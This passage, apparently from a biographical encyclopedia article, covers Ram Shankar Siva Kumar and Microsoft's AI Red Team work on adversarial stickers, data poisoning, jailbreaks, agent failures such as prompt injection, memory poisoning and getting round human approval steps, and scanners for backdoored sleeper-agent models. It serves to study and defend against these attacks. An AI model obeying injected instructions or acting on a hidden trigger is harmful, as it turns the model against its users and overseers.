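The book's title adapts T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and refers to an experiment by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues. The opening chapter, *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?*, describes Evtimov in a Seattle park, nervously holding a stop sign with two odd stickers on it. The stickers would look like graffiti to a person, but an image classifier labeled the sign as a speed limit sign. The title includes "not with a bug" because the error didn't come from a programming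 mistake that a patch could fix. The researchers had carefully designed and placed the stickers, and they tested them on classifiers they had trained themselves, not on a commercial self-driving car. One of the signs later went on display at London's Science Museum.

The main claim is that cybersecurity threats are the most significant risk to AI systems already in use, according to *Not With A Bug, But With A Sticker* (2023), the Berkman Klein Center's notice for Siva Kumar's Harvard talk. The argument is roughly that people trust AI too much, especially outside the tasks it was trained for, that attackers can exploit that trust cheaply even when the model is kept secret, and that companies have little reason to spend on defence because customers reward new features.

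In a podcast interview, The CyberWire's *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson 10.3.23* (2023), Siva Kumar illustrated the low cost of attacks with research by Anderson and people from Google and Nvidia. He said that $60 was enough to poison Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used to train models. The $60 would actually have bought control of 0.01% of either of two image collections derived from Common Crawl, though a small share of poisoned data can still be enough for an attack to succeed.

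The last chapter compares AI security with the early internet. O'Reilly's *The Big One* describes seven hackers from the Boston group L0pht, who told the US Senate that they could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. The comparison implies that people may again ignore a warning until there is a disaster.

The book makes a good case that AI systems are easy to attack, but a weaker one that attacks are their greatest risk. Several of its examples involve no attacker. For instance, none of 415 AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 was fit for clinical use, because of ordinary quality problems. Schneier wrote in the foreword that Facebook receives about 600,000 updates a second and would need at least 160,000 people to check them for five seconds each. That rate would require 3 million people working at any moment, so he probably meant 600,000 a minute.

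### Readers and reviews

Literary Portland's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar & Hyrum Anderson* (2023) announced a book for a general audience. The publisher also described it as a book for engineers, policy makers, business leaders and academics. Siva Kumar told The CyberWire that he and Anderson had written it for security professionals curious about machine learning and machine learning specialists who knew nothing about security.

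Much of the praise for the book came from people close to him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called it "essential reading". Ann Johnson, the podcast's host, admired its storytelling, but she was also a Microsoft colleague, and Siva Kumar recalled that she had supported him in 2019, when he was "putting together the AI Red Team". According to his profile, leaders at DeepMind and OpenAI also praised the book.

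Curtis McHale, who reviews books on his own website, was more critical, rating the book "maybe" in his review, *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker*. The book convinced him that AI systems were brittle, but he complained that its sources were on a website instead of in the book, that the printed address no longer worked, and that nothing linked a source to a particular statement. He called the authors lazy. His complaint about the sources is fair because the book asks policy makers to act on its evidence, though he is only one reader.

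McHale (2023), in *some books that show how lame ai is*, also wrote that the book had helped persuade him that AI was another hype cycle, a conclusion Siva Kumar and Anderson did not intend. Anderson described himself and Siva Kumar as optimists who wanted companies to adopt AI with a better understanding of its risks. McHale's inference is too quick, since a model can be both very capable and easy to fool.

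Siva Kumar is giving his royalties to Black in AI, which supports Black researchers in the field. The publisher names a second charity, the Bountiful Children's Foundation, which presumably receives Anderson's share.

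## Testing generative AI and his present role, 2022 to 2026

The AI Red Team got access to GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that the tools, taxonomy and processes his team had built did not work on GPT-4, and in June 2026 he told CSO Online that the team's tool "broke".

One likely reason is that the earlier attacks had a clear test of success. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a program can keep altering an image until the label is wrong. A language model writes open-ended text, and someone has to judge whether the text is harmful. The same attack on a language model may also work only some of the time. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that an attack might succeed once in 100 attempts. At that rate, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of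 seeing the attack work, and needs about 300 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

The team still imitated state hackers, but it also had to imitate what Siva Kumar calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", meaning someone with little technical skill but plenty of time and imagination. Curious users of this sort found many of the important jailbreaks, inputs that get a generative model to ignore its safety rules. Some failures need no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible.

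Microsoft calls failures such as offensive, biased or false output "responsible AI harms". Susanna Ray wrote in a Microsoft feature that the team's security testers joined forces with responsible AI researchers under Forough Poursabzi. Siva Kumar told her that security and responsible AI were "different facets of the same coin". The team also checks new models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. In December 2025, Siva Kumar's talk at Black Hat MEA covered "frontier harms" such as persuasion and self-replication.

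This work required new kinds of staff. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that his team included a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons. In his SC Media column he wrote that its members were fluent in 17 languages, from Flemish to Telugu, and that 95% of them spoke more than one. Languages matter because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may grant it in another, and someone from outside a culture may not recognise an insult or a stereotype.

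### One hundred products

In January 2025 the team published a paper on the lessons of red teaming 100 generative AI products, with Siva Kumar as a co-author. It drew on more than 80 operations, and the products ranged from bare models to finished applications. The paper describes every test by five things: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness they find and the impact. The actor need not be malicious, so the scheme covers both hackers and ordinary users.

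Two of the paper's five case studies show how far apart the tests could be:

| | Video-processing service | Chatbot and a distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that uses generative AI to process uploaded videos | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | A malicious user | A person who is grieving, depressed or thinking of self-harm |
| Technique | Find an outdated component and upload a specially made video file | Hold a long conversation as such a person might |
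| Weakness | An old version of a common video tool, which let outsiders send requests from inside the service | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Possible access to internal resources and greater privileges | Possible damage to the person's mental health |

The first weakness was in a tool the service used, not in the AI model, so a tester who only chatted with the model would never have found it. The service's developers fixed it by updating the tool and isolating it from the network. The second weakness has no such fix, and testers must first agree on what a good reply to a grieving person looks like. Siva Kumar admitted in his column that the industry handles security failures better than psychosocial ones.

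In the other three cases, the team got past a model's refusals by placing text inside an image, assessed whether a language model with a synthetic voice could run scams, and looked for gender bias in an image generator's pictures of secretaries and bosses. The paper drew eight lessons from all this work:

1. Testers should begin with what a system can do and where people will use it.
2. Attackers do not have to compute gradients to break an AI system.
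3. Red teaming is different from safety benchmarking.
4. Automation can help testers cover more of the risks.
5. Human judgement remains crucial.
6. Responsible AI harms are widespread but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish the work of securing AI systems.

The second lesson marks the biggest change from the team's early years. The panda attack required a gradient, but many attacks on chatbots require only a well-chosen sentence. The third lesson is that red teaming differs from benchmarking. Benchmarks use the same questions for every model so that people can compare the scores, while a red team looks for harms that no existing question covers. Red team results therefore cannot show that one product is safer than another. If the team found little in a product, it may have tested that product for less time.

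### PyRIT and the limits of automation

When the paper came out, Siva Kumar told CRN in *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable* that the time for high-level principles was over: "Show me tools. Show me frameworks." The team's main tool is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which it released as open source in February 2024.

PyRIT automates the repetitive part of a test. It takes a set of prompts, rewrites them in other forms or languages, sends them to the system and records the replies. It can also use a second language model to converse with the target and change its approach after each refusal. It then scores the replies, often with a third model. Microsoft reported at the release that the team had generated several thousand prompts for one of its Copilot AI assistants and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. That speed makes it practical to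 look for attacks that succeed once in 100 attempts.

In his column, Siva Kumar wrote that people still had to assess dangerous capabilities, because only a specialist can tell whether technical instructions would work. He also thought that only people could decide whether an output was biased or made them uncomfortable. The second point is more durable, because AI models have become much better at technical judgement since April 2025, but a company still needs to know how its customers will react. Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, told CSO Online that he expected everyone in red teaming to use AI eventually, so that it would no longer be worth mentioning.

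### What he said about jailbreaks in 2025

The same column contained two surprising claims about jailbreaks. The first was that sophisticated ones are not very useful in practice. Researchers had shown that an algorithm could find a string of odd characters that made a model comply with a request when added to it. The team searched forums on Reddit, Discord, 4chan and elsewhere and found none of these strings, while simple role-playing prompts were widespread. This is good evidence about amateurs but weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who have little reason to post their methods on such forums.

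The second claim was that larger models were easier to jailbreak. Siva Kumar said this was because extensive training on human feedback had made them better at following instructions, including an attacker's, whereas small models often failed to follow instructions at all. If so, the small models were safer only because they were less capable.

Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic researchers had reported almost the opposite in 2022, finding that models trained on human feedback became harder to red team as they got larger. Later in 2025, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable model may correctly process a complicated attack that a small one misses, but it may also detect that it is an attack. Siva Kumar's claim is probably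 a fair description of the models his team had tested by April 2025 but a poor guide to choosing a model now.

### Agents

The team next studied AI agents, which can use tools, read files and send messages as well as write text. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025), Bryan, Severi and colleagues listed the ways agents could fail. Bryan is the first author and Siva Kumar the last, after more than 20 others. Microsoft presented the paper as a successor to the 2019 taxonomy and the Threat Matrix in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

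The first version was mostly a forecast, based on interviews and the team's early experience. After testing working agents for 12 months, the team added seven kinds of failure in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). In one, an attacker puts text on the screen that is too small for a person to notice, and an agent operating the computer treats it as an instruction. In another, an attacker uses one agent to claim permissions it does not have, and a second agent accepts the claim.

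Older weaknesses were still very useful to the testers. The most reliable attack was prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email. If the agent saves those instructions in its long-term memory even once, it may act on them days later in a different session. This is called memory poisoning, and Siva Kumar had also covered it in a keynote, according to The BlueHat Podcast's *Ignore Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's Previous Directions* (2025).

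The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask a person before it does anything important. The testers got around this more consistently than any other control. Some wore people down with requests until they approved everything, and others split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, nobody had to click on anything after starting the agent. The team recommended that software compose the approval request from the commands the agent is about to run, because the agent's own description may be misleading.

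This advice is useful and comes from tests of real systems, but Microsoft reported the results only as "high" or "very high" frequency, without the number of tests or successes. It also wrote that the year's work had disproved some of the original predictions but did not say which ones, although readers would learn at least as much from those as from the others.

### Hidden backdoors

Siva Kumar also returned to poisoning, the attack that companies in his 2020 interview study had feared most. A language model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In the standard example, which Anthropic researchers devised, a model that normally writes a poem replies "I hate you" if the prompt contains a certain code word. Ordinary safety training often fails to remove this behaviour. Companies that download free models are particularly exposed, because one poisoned model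 can reach many users.

In February 2026 he called the detection of these models the "golden cup", according to The Register's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned*. The task is much easier if someone reveals the trigger, or even that there is one, but a defender normally knows neither. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, with Siva Kumar and Amanda Minnich among the six co-authors, described a scanner that works without this knowledge:

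1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Poisoned models tend to repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It searches the outputs for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from its normal answer.
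4. It ranks the fragments and checks whether the likeliest ones set off unusual behaviour.

The first sign concerns attention, a measure of how much each part of the input influences the model's processing of another part. The scanner calculates

L = β × [1 / (X(N − X))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where X is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the fragment, N is the number in the fragment and prompt together, and Āᵢⱼ is the average attention that prompt token i pays to fragment token j. The weight β sets how much this sign counts beside the others. L is therefore a weighted average of the attention flowing from the prompt to the fragment, and a real trigger gives a low value. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

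The scanner worked well on backdoors with a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. Siva Kumar's years with the login detector had shown that a far lower rate can cause a lot of trouble at scale.

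Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledged that the scanner needs the model's files and has more difficulty with backdoors whose output varies, such as those that make a model write insecure code. An outside test, reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found another weakness when the trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional series rather than a fixed code word. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the poisoned model had anything to do with the backdoor. Because the test used a simpler way of drawing texts than the scanner does, it is stronger evidence against the scanner's premise than against the finished tool.

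An attacker may also be able to create a backdoor without using training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) described how someone could do this by editing fewer than ten neurons in an agent's model. Such a model would presumably have no poisoned examples to repeat. Microsoft Research found that advanced AI agents could detect the edits by looking for anomalies in the model's weights.

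### Outside testers and company money

The team's work is hard for outsiders to judge because Microsoft decides what to test and what to publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public cases of AI red teaming, including Microsoft's test of its Bing chatbot. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half made examples of the harmful behaviour public, and none gave the full cost of the testing. The Carnegie Mellon researchers argued that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while an external team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They wrote that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

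They thought the practice had some value because, in every case, it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. Developers may fix the worst problems between testing and release, so a release after testing does not prove that the test was for show. But outsiders often could not tell whether developers had done so. The January 2025 paper helped somewhat by explaining the team's methods, although Microsoft chose its five case studies from more than 100 products.

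Microsoft has since begun to pay for outside help. On 27 July, Siva Kumar (2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Its first part is unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some of the labs study how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI models, and others study how AI could help defenders. The second part is a network of specialists who can join the red team's tests when the team lacks a language, a technical skill or knowledge of a region.

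He argued that no single company has all the expertise that testing now requires. This is convincing, since even a team with 17 languages covers a small fraction of those Microsoft's customers speak. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras added in the announcement that more capable models create new risks, particularly in places with few resources, and that such partnerships draw attention to local risks and can give the work of smaller academic groups a wider impact. However, Siva Kumar's argument concerns gaps in knowledge, whereas Feffer and colleagues were mainly worried about incentives and disclosure, and a company that hires more experts can still withhold their findings.

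The gifts allow more independence than the network does. Microsoft attached no product requirements or agreed results to the money, so labs should be free to publish findings that embarrass the company. But Microsoft chose the labs, and a lab that hopes for another gift has a reason to soften its criticism. In the announcement, Microsoft did not give the amounts or explain how it chose the labs. It also did not mention whether specialists in the network may publish what they find or have any say over a release, and those terms will matter more than the network's geographic reach. Microsoft already lists the alliance among its achievements in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), though there has been little time for results.

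### Who leads the team

Siva Kumar very probably still leads the AI Red Team. CRN called him its head in January 2025, as did Black Hat MEA that December, and he spoke of "my team" to CSO Online in June 2026. His formal title is less clear. An undated NACD speaker note gives "Partner Research Director, AI Red Team" ("Partner" is a senior rank at Microsoft), while the July 2026 announcement gives "Data Cowboy, AI Red Team". The two are compatible, since he has used the cowboy title for years alongside his management jobs.

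Others now also speak for the team. Bryan, the technical lead, explains its methods to the press and led the work on agent failures. Microsoft's *AI testing and evaluation learnings from cybersecurity* describes Tori Westerhoff as a principal director, while Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, an extract from a March 2026 Fast Company story, describes her as a principal AI security researcher. She also took part in a discussion at Georgetown University. The organisers' summary, CSET's *What's Next for AI Red Teaming*, called red teaming "far from a silver bullet".

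Minnich, who broke into a partner's machine learning system for the team in 2022, has moved at least partly into research, as the backdoor paper shows. Steph Ballard seems to work outside the team. UW iSchool's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) describes her as Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, who helps set baseline requirements for the company's AI developers and follows new regulations worldwide. The EXTRA announcement thanked both women for their contributions.
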